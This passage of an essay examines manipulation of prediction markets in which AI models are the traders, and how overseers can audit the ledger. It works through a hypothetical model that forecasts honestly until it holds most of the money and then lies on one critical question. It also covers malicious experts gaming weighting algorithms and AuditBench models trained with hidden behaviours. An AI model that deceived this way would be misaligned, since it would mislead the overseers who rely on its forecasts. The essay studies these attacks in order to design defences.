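A manipulator loses money to traders with better forecasts, so each false bet leaves it with less influence over the next price. In a Kelly market, this also limits the total harm. The other traders together bet like a single trader, so by the regret bound, a manipulator that starts with a share w of the money can add at most −ln(1 − w) nats to the market's total log loss, provided that the others' forecasts don't depend on the price. If it starts with 20 percent, the limit is 0.22 nats over any number of questions.

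With a logarithmic market maker, the manipulator's starting budget sets a similar cap. Abernethy and colleagues also prove that, in this market, an informed trader with any money left expects a profit whenever it disagrees with the price, so its budget should grow until the budget no longer restricts its trades. But this expected profit is based on the trader's own beliefs, so a confidently wrong trader expects a profit too.

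In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) go further and argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt economist Albert Kyle's standard model of financial markets, in which informed traders hide among "noise traders" who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. They add a manipulator that wants the price near some target and incurs a loss proportional to the square of the gap between them. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but are unsure of its target.

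The average target then has no effect on prices, because the other traders expect the push and bet against it. If they know that the supplier's model adds 0.08 on average, they can subtract 0.08. The unpredictable part remains as noise. More noise makes informed trading more profitable, so traders put more effort into getting informed, and the price can become more accurate on average.

A 2004 version of Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* models traders as risk-neutral and able to choose how much effort to spend on information. A Kelly market has neither feature. Its traders limit their stakes and don't adjust their beliefs for a known manipulator, so the price stays at 0.58 until settlement moves the money. A designer could come closer to Hanson and Oprea's model by letting traders buy extra computing time with their winnings, but the ledger would then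 need to account for money leaving the market.

The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Hanson's site Overcoming Bias, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will get more accurate as the number of wealthy interests known to want to manipulate it grows, and it cites two laboratory experiments in support.

### Evidence from markets among people

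Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran markets in which eight traders bet on which of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one false state and half could rule out the other, so together they had the answer. Four managers watched the prices and voted on a policy. In some rounds, two traders earned a large bonus if the managers chose a policy that hurt everyone else.

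Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90 percent of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75 percent when everyone knew they were present and 68 percent when the others knew only that there was a 50 percent chance they were. When there were no manipulators but the managers thought there might be, distrust led the managers to give up 37 percent of what they could have gained by following the prices. When there were manipulators, the managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market altogether. Choo and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative.

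These markets lasted two minutes each, which left little time for correction. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested what happens over weeks. They chose 817 live markets on Manifold, a play-money site whose users could turn winnings into charitable donations. In a random third of the markets, they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third they bought "no" until it fell by 5, and they left the rest alone. This created a gap of about 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups.

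The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had therefore undone less than half of the push in two months. Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Type of market | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47 percent |
| Not on Metaculus | 23 percent |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51 percent |
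| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 19 percent |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33 percent |
| Number of traders below the median | 17 percent |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level, but all three differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. In the model, a manipulation lasts because traders treat the price as evidence. If they adopt the price as their own belief, nobody bets against the manipulation and its effect never fades. A second source such as Metaculus gives traders less reason to adopt the market price as their belief.

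The experiment is strong evidence that small pushes can last in markets with little trading. It's weaker evidence about markets with more money at stake, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about 2 dollars to move by 5 points, so traders had little to gain from correcting the price. In a follow-up, 4-point pushes in 110 real-money markets also left a lasting gap over six days, though the trades averaged only 16 dollars. The harm to accuracy was slight. If the right price is 0.50, a remaining error of about 3 points adds roughly 0.002 nats to the expected log loss.

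*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with 100 ordinary bettors and one very rich bettor with a fixed, wrong belief. It also derives a formula in which the lasting price error equals the rich bettor's share of the money times the error in its belief. In the simulation, the rich bettor needed about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful price error, but its belief was off by only 0.1, so the formula gives an error of 0.04. A manipulator who bet as if its belief were further from the truth would need less money to cause the same error.

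Smart and colleagues find that the distortion can last longer when the other bettors follow the price closely. In the supplier's market, if each honest trader moves its belief halfway towards the price, the false bet raises the price by 0.133 instead of 0.08.

### What changes when the traders are models

In an open market, a mispriced contract attracts outsiders with money and knowledge, whose trades help correct the price. A ledger with a fixed list of models has no outsiders, so only the models already in it can correct the price.

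On the other hand, a manipulator can't bring in outside money either. A model can bet only what its designer gave it and what it has won since, whereas on Polymarket in 2024 one French trader bet 45 million dollars on Donald Trump and temporarily pushed up his odds. The designer can also hide the price until every model has submitted its probability, which prevents the learning from prices that made Rasooly and Rozzi's manipulations last. And if questions settle every few minutes, a model that routinely misreports its probabilities will have little money left by the end of the day, whereas many of the Manifold markets had months to run.

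But losses may not deter a model. A person who loses 10,000 dollars can no longer spend it on something else, whereas play money is useful only for influencing later prices. A model built to influence one particular price therefore has no reason to avoid going bankrupt on that question. The designer also can't assume that manipulators are rare or act separately, since one supplier may own several of the models.

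### Honest until it matters

The most worrying manipulator forecasts honestly until it holds most of the money, then misleads on one important question. Suppose the supplier's model starts with 20 percent of the money and is the best forecaster, beating the others' combined forecast by 0.1 nats per question. After 60 questions it has 99 percent of the money.

The next question is whether a new update contains a serious fault. The honest traders, who hold the remaining 1 percent, assign this a probability of 0.95. The supplier's model assigns it 0.01, so the price is 0.019. The firm installs the update, the fault appears, and the market loses 3.9 nats. The regret bound permits this because it limits the market's excess loss over the honest traders from that point on only to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which leaves room for one disastrously wrong price.

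The supplier's model also loses surprisingly little by lying. It still has 51 percent of the money after settlement, because the honest traders had too little money to win more from it. Its loss would be 4.6 nats measured against an honest twin, but the market has no such twin to take the money.

The manipulator's total harm still stays within the earlier limit of 0.22 nats. The supplier's model lowered the market's total log loss by 4.4 nats while it bet honestly, and it can later add 4.6, a net increase of 0.22. But the early reduction may have come from trivial questions.

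A manipulator can also use up the 4.6 nats slowly. A price that differs from the true probability by d has an expected excess loss of at least 2d² nats. If the honest traders' combined forecast is right and the manipulator doesn't know the outcomes in advance, it can move the price 0.2 away from the true probability on about 57 questions, on average, before the 4.6 nats run out.

Its past record can't be used to predict the manipulation, since every earlier forecast was honest. Competition does limit this strategy. The supplier's model got 99 percent of the money because no other trader forecast as well. If an honest trader had started with the same balance and made equally good forecasts, their balances would have stayed equal, and the manipulator could never have held more than half the money. So the danger is greatest when one trader knows much more than the rest, which is also when the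 market is most useful.

### Malicious experts in online learning

Computer scientists study a similar problem, in which a program weights several experts by their past accuracy and one expert wants the program to fail. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) describes a model with two experts. One is honest and gives the right yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability. The other knows every answer in advance and chooses when to lie. The program's forecast is the weighted average of their answers. Each time an expert is wrong, the program multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1. The program's loss is the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome.

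If the malicious expert must fix its whole plan beforehand, it can't raise the program's average loss above the honest expert's in the long run. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) shows that it can do more harm by reacting to events. The malicious expert lies until the honest expert is right, at which point the malicious expert loses weight. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the malicious expert's weight exactly, and starts lying again.

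Suppose the honest expert is right 80 percent of the time, both experts start with equal weight, and each mistake halves an expert's weight. Following the honest expert alone would give an average loss of 0.20. The alternating strategy raises it to 0.227, and Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise it above 0.36. The extra loss continues for as long as the program runs. Their remedy is to make the penalty for each mistake milder over time, which brings the average loss back to 0.20 in the long run. Over 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 0.012 a round.

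A Kelly market judged by log loss doesn't have this weakness. If the honest expert gives its answers a probability of 0.8 and starts with half the money, the market's total log loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most 0.69 nats, however the dishonest expert alternates. But if the honest expert bets as though it were certain instead of stating 0.8, its first mistake bankrupts it and leaves the dishonest expert with all the money.

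Some changes that help the market adapt to a changing world also make manipulation possible again. For example, a tax that keeps losing traders solvent also funds manipulators. With ten traders and a tax of 1 percent a round, a bankrupt manipulator that doesn't bet for 100 rounds ends up with 6.3 percent of the market's total money, which it can use to bet dishonestly again.

### What the defences cost

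A designer can cap each trader's share of the money. The table shows how this works when the other traders hold the rest of the money. In the second column, the capped trader assigns the fault a probability of 0.01 and the others assign it 0.95. In the third, the capped trader correctly assigns 0.90 on an ordinary question, while the others assign 0.50.

| Largest share allowed | Price of the fault | Expected extra loss per ordinary question (nats) |
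|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| 90 percent | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 50 percent | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 20 percent | 0.76 | 0.25 |

A cap of 90 percent barely reduces the market's accuracy, but it also does little to prevent manipulation. A cap of 50 percent would probably make the firm reconsider the update, but it would lose the market about 116 nats over 1,000 ordinary questions. The loss is small only when the other traders are nearly as good as the best one. Caps also have to apply to owners instead of accounts, or the supplier will enter five models. Human markets have used similar limits; Smart and colleagues note that the American site PredictIt capped each trader at 3,500 dollars per market as of 2025.

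Another defence is to ask a person when wealthy traders disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a rule of this kind for a Bayesian program that learns to imitate a person. The program ranks its models of the person by credence and considers every model whose credence is at least a fraction α of the total credence in that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the person to choose.

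We can apply this rule to the fault by treating wealth as credence and setting α at 0.001, so that the honest traders still count with 1 percent of the wealth. The lowest probability for "fault" is 0.01 and the lowest for "no fault" is 0.05, so the program asks a person with the remaining probability of 0.94. The manipulator's 99 percent share no longer helps it, because the rule lets a small but credible minority stop the program from acting alone.

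Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model is on the list with starting credence w, the chance that it ever drops out of the serious group is at most α/w. When α is 0.001, a true model that starts at 10 percent has at most a 1 percent chance of dropping out. The proof assumes that some model on the list is exactly right, which they admit is often unrealistic. If all the serious models share an error, there is no disagreement to prompt a question.

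This defence takes up the person's time. Cohen and colleagues' bound on the number of questions is too weak to be useful here. For two actions and the values above, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking only to about 500 billion. In their toy example, though, a program imitating a travel agent, with about half a million models on its list, asked for help around 487 times in 32,768 steps and lost no clients. A trader could try to waste the person's time by disagreeing with everyone, but each answer settles a bet. A trader that starts with 10 percent of the wealth and gives a probability of 0.01 to events that the others correctly rate at 0.95 falls below the 0.1 percent threshold after two such events occur.

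The designer can also weight settlement by what is at stake, so that a trader can't buy influence over important questions with success on trivial ones. Give each question a weight k, let K be the largest weight, and have the ledger stake a fraction s = k/K of every trader's Kelly amount. The price is still the wealth-weighted average. At settlement, a trader's share is multiplied by 1 − s + s(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the trader and the price gave to what happened. This factor is at least (p/q)^s, because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean with the same weights. By the same steps as in the ordinary regret bound, the market's total excess loss over trader i, with each question counted k times, is at most

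K ln(1/w_i).

If the fault question has a weight of 100 and ordinary questions have a weight of 1, the supplier's model would need tens of thousands of ordinary questions, instead of 60, to reach 99 percent of the money. But because money moves so slowly on ordinary questions, a market with ten equally funded traders could lose up to 230 nats more than the best of them on those questions alone. With a market maker, a designer can get a similar effect by raising b on important questions, which makes each nat of harm cost a trader more. By Abernethy and colleagues' accounting, the trader's starting budget would still cap its net harm, now weighted by importance.

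Nobody seems to have tested this kind of weighting against manipulators. It works only if important questions are resolved often enough for traders to build a track record on them. The weights should also stay secret, because a manipulator that can see them knows which question to save its lie for.

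## What a record of bets shows an overseer

Several defences against manipulation depend on a person noticing that a wealthy trader disagrees with the rest. An overseer can easily check this in a market of models, because the ledger records each trader's probability, stake, wealth, gains and losses for every question. A single combined model would give the overseer only the final probability.

### One disputed price

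Suppose three traders started with equal money and have bet on 400 software patches. They now hold 1,000 dollars between them, and the market gives a new patch a 0.27 chance of containing a fault. The engineer who has to approve the patch thinks this is too low. The patch changes how the program uses memory, as 30 of the earlier patches did.

| | Trader A | Trader B | Trader C |
|---|---|---|---|
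| Wealth (dollars) | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Probability of a fault | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Stake (dollars) | 378 on "no fault" | 53 on "fault" | 86 on "fault" |
| Total log loss, 370 ordinary patches | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| Total log loss, 30 memory patches | 18.0 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Price without this trader | 0.525 | 0.214 | 0.200 |

The last row comes from a short formula. Trader i contributes w_i p_i to the price q, so we subtract that amount and divide by the share of the money that remains:

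price without i = (q − w_i p_i) / (1 − w_i).

Without trader A, the market price would be (0.27 − 0.06)/0.40, or 0.525, meaning the patch is slightly more likely to be faulty than not. The price is therefore low because of A's bets.

A has six times as much money as C because its total log loss over the 400 patches is 1.8 nats lower. But A's lead comes entirely from ordinary patches. On memory patches, C's log loss was 1.8 nats lower. The ratio of two traders' wealth depends only on their own probabilities, so the engineer can recompute the ledger using only the memory patches. A, B and C would then hold 10, 28 and 62 percent of the money, and the price would be 0.68.

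That is a good reason to inspect the patch, but not proof that C is right. If A's probabilities were exactly correct, C would still have up to a one in six chance of getting ahead by a factor of six through luck. An engineer who tried ten unrelated ways of sorting the patches would have up to an 84 percent chance of finding such a lead in at least one of them. The engineer should therefore choose the categories before anyone looks at the results.

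The ledger has to store probabilities as well as stakes, because different beliefs can lead to the same stake. At a price of 0.50, a trader that stakes 20 percent of its wealth may be a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.60 or a half Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.70. When traders bet different fractions of the Kelly amount, the removal formula must use the confidence-and-wealth weights of Beygelzimer and colleagues instead of w_i.

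### What a trader has been worth

The same arithmetic gives a trader's value over the whole run. If trader i started with a share w_i and now has w_i′, removing it from the entire history would have raised the market's total log loss by

ln((1 − w_i) / (1 − w_i′)).

This assumes that the others would have made the same forecasts. A has reduced the market's loss by 0.51 nats, while C has increased it by 0.30. An overseer who looked only at these totals would drop C, even though it is the best forecaster of memory faults.

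Removing traders one at a time can also hide a shared influence. If two identical traders with 300 dollars each replaced A, removing either one would raise the price only to 0.34, but removing both would raise it to 0.525. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) therefore proposes two measures of a model's importance. The simple one compares the accuracy of the combined forecast with and without the model. The other, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages that comparison over every possible subset of the other models. This second measure is practical for about ten models, but 30 models have more than a billion subsets. Kim, Ray and Reich's software package, *modelimportance* (2026), calculates scores of this kind.

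Kim and colleagues applied the measures to equally weighted averages of COVID-19 forecasts. For deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most important. It was the only one whose forecast was too high, so it offset the others' errors. Across 50 states and 109 weeks, the more accurate models were usually more important, but the model that contributed most ranked second in accuracy.

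The Massachusetts outlier would have lost money in a Kelly market that week. A trader's wealth measures how well it forecasts alone, which can differ a lot from how much it improves the combined forecast.

### Bankroll as a public score

In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Michael Beuoy proposes scoring forecasting models by their running bankrolls. In his basketball example, Bob and Alice forecast the chance of a home win at the start of each quarter. Bob forecasts 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent, and Alice forecasts 50, 50, 80 and 80. Their average log losses are equal because they made the same forecasts in a different order. But Alice wins $9.45 from Bob because she forecast 50 percent a quarter before he did, and 80 percent a quarter before he returned to it.

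Bob and Alice agree by the fourth quarter, so their open bets cancel and the result of the game doesn't affect the payout. Even if the home team lost, Alice would profit from having moved to 80 percent first. This is a weakness if profit is used to measure credibility. Until an event settles, the market values each trader's bets at prices the traders themselves set, so a model gains by anticipating the other models' estimates. If the same false report misleads all the models, the first to act on it makes money.

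Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game in which the first side to 100 points wins, provided it leads by two. One model used the true chance of winning each point and the other had a fault. He ran 10,000 games for each fault and counted how often each scoring method ranked the correct model higher.

| Fault in the wrong model | Bankroll | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
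| Puts the chance per point at 53 percent instead of 50 | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Puts the chance per point at 50 percent instead of 53 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Follows an irrelevant variable | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Averaged over the first two rows, bankroll and log loss are nearly equal, at 65.7 and 65.2 percent. Bankroll's advantage comes mainly from the last two rows, where the faulty model changes its forecast for no good reason and loses a little money each time.

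Carrying balances from game to game helped much more. Beuoy compared 110 pairs of models with different point probabilities. After one game, bankroll was the most accurate score for 50 pairs and the other scores were for 46. After five games, bankroll was the most accurate for 98 pairs and the others for 11. This is probably partly because averaging log loss over every point treats hundreds of forecasts of one result as separate evidence. In every simulation one of the two models was exactly right, so the results don't show how bankroll ranks two wrong models, which is the usual situation.

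There is little real data. In four American football games, one model had the larger bankroll, but the other had the better average log loss. Over the 2022 baseball season, two forecasters of division winners finished almost level, at 50.9 and 49.1 percent on average.

The longest test covered 84 basketball playoff games and more than 31,000 plays. FiveThirtyEight's model finished with 63.8 percent of the money and Beuoy's own model with the rest. But late in the playoffs, FiveThirtyEight's model had only 47 percent. Then Boston, a point behind with a second left, scored and won. FiveThirtyEight's model had given Boston a 19 percent chance of winning, and Beuoy's had given it 5 percent, so the basket raised FiveThirtyEight's share to 69 percent. The update is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the final balance would probably think months of basketball had shown one model to be better.

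In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) score an election model by the profit of an imaginary trader who believes its forecasts and bets at the prices on a real prediction market, so the models don't have to judge one another. For the 2024 American elections, no model beat the market on the headline contract, though some clearly did on less visible races. The rankings held over a wide range of assumptions about the trader's attitude to risk. Where outside prices exist, an overseer of a small model market could use them in the same way.

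### Separating skill from luck

An overseer can easily correct for starting money, which the ledger records, but correcting for luck is much harder. If A had started with twice as much money as C, its six-to-one lead would reflect only a threefold gain over C from forecasting.

Real markets suggest how much skill a record of bets might show. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates the profits of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money site, into those from betting on whether events would happen and those from betting on when. Of 13,241 accounts with enough bets on timing, 7.8 percent had significant profits at the 5 percent level. Since chance alone would produce many of these, the paper estimates that only 1.4 to 3.8 percent had real skill at timing, and almost none had skill at predicting whether an event would occur. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) found more persistence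 with a different test, in which 44 percent of accounts classed as skilled kept that label on other events.

Profits on such sites can also come from how an account trades. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites evidence that accounts that post offers for others to accept have an advantage. A ledger that makes every model bet on the same questions at the same price removes this advantage, so its balances should be easier to interpret than Polymarket's, though they still need to be based on many settled questions.

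### Who counts as a trader

A group of Kelly bettors acts like a single Kelly bettor, so many different sets of traders produce the same price. For example, A and B could merge into one trader with 900 dollars and a belief of 0.20 without changing the price. But the engineer would then see one dominant trader and one that disagrees with it, and removing the dominant trader would give a price of 0.90 instead of 0.525.

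Attribution is therefore useful only if the traders correspond to something identifiable outside the market. An engineer who learns that the model trained on security reports lowered the price knows where to look, which wouldn't be true if the record showed only that account 7 did. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosing which model is behind each account.

### What the betting adds to the record

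None of the calculations on the three traders needs a market. A program that averages the models by Bayes' rule could store the same table, with credence in place of wealth, and use the same removal formula. Abstention doesn't require a market either, since Koolen and colleagues handle it within an ordinary Bayesian mixture. The models also don't have to share private information, because the mixture uses only each model's probability.

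Betting adds useful information when separately owned models choose their own wagers. In the wagering mechanism of Luo and colleagues, a model's wager grows with its expected advantage over its rivals, which gives an overseer new information. A company can also train its model to wager well without seeing anyone else's forecasts, because it can calculate the model's lead over its rivals from the model's own payout and wager. The lead equals the payout divided by the wager, plus c times the wager, where c is a constant set by the designer.

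In practice, the wagers were only moderately informative. Luo and colleagues gave each question a score of 1 if the model with the best forecast had the largest wager, 1/2 if it had the second largest, and so on. The wagers averaged 0.55 on medical exams, barely above the 0.52 expected from ordering four models at random. They averaged 0.83 on general knowledge, but giving all the weight to the strongest model scored the same. When one model had seen a relevant abstract, the wagers scored 0.73. So wagers can produce a good combined forecast even if they are a poor guide to which model to trust on a particular question.

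### From weights to reasons

The ledger shows an overseer why A's opinion counts for so much, but not why A rates the patch as safe. A may have checked the memory code or only recognised the programmer's name. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in human markets, where prices show what a crowd believes but not why, and proposes paying traders for evidence as well as forecasts. The reward for evidence is larger when the market is more uncertain. A language model checks submissions, and traders can stake money on a dispute. If nobody will observe an outcome, the market can settle based on the evidence collected.

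For the disputed patch, a trader might submit a test that makes the program crash. This evidence is useful because the engineer can check it without trusting the trader. But the trader may have formed its belief for another reason. For example, a model could recognise the programmer's name, bet on that basis, and then find a plausible argument to submit.

### Would the record help an auditor?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of whether people or AI auditors find faults faster with a betting record. The nearest evidence comes from logs of AI agent systems. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and asked language models to find the component responsible for each failure. With full logs, the models identified the component 66 percent of the time and the exact step at fault 30 percent of the time. With only the components'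 outputs, those rates were 54 and 17 percent. A list of probabilities and stakes is closer to the outputs-only log, so a designer should store each trader's inputs alongside its bets.

More information doesn't always help an overseer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and set an AI investigator to find them. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time by chatting with the models, and 30.9 percent when it also had transcripts from an automated audit. With a tool that generated varied prompts, it succeeded 58 percent of the time. They found that investigators sometimes neglected a useful tool or couldn't separate its signal from noise. An auditor with 400 rows of bets could easily have the same trouble.

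An experiment also needs a control group of auditors who get a description of the traders but not their bets. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors transcripts of a model's past behaviour and found that the auditors then provoked much more cheating on coding tasks. But giving them only the abstract of the test that produced the transcripts had most of the same effect. Any benefit to auditors of a market might likewise come from knowing what its traders are rather than from seeing the bets.

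A direct test would be to plant a fault in one of ten models in a market and ask auditors to find it. Some auditors would see only the price and a description of the models, others would also see each model's current probability and wealth, and the rest would get the full history. If those with the full history found the fault sooner, without wrongly accusing more models, that would be good evidence that the record helps. In some trials, all ten models should have the same fault, because the record would then contain no disagreement for an auditor to notice.
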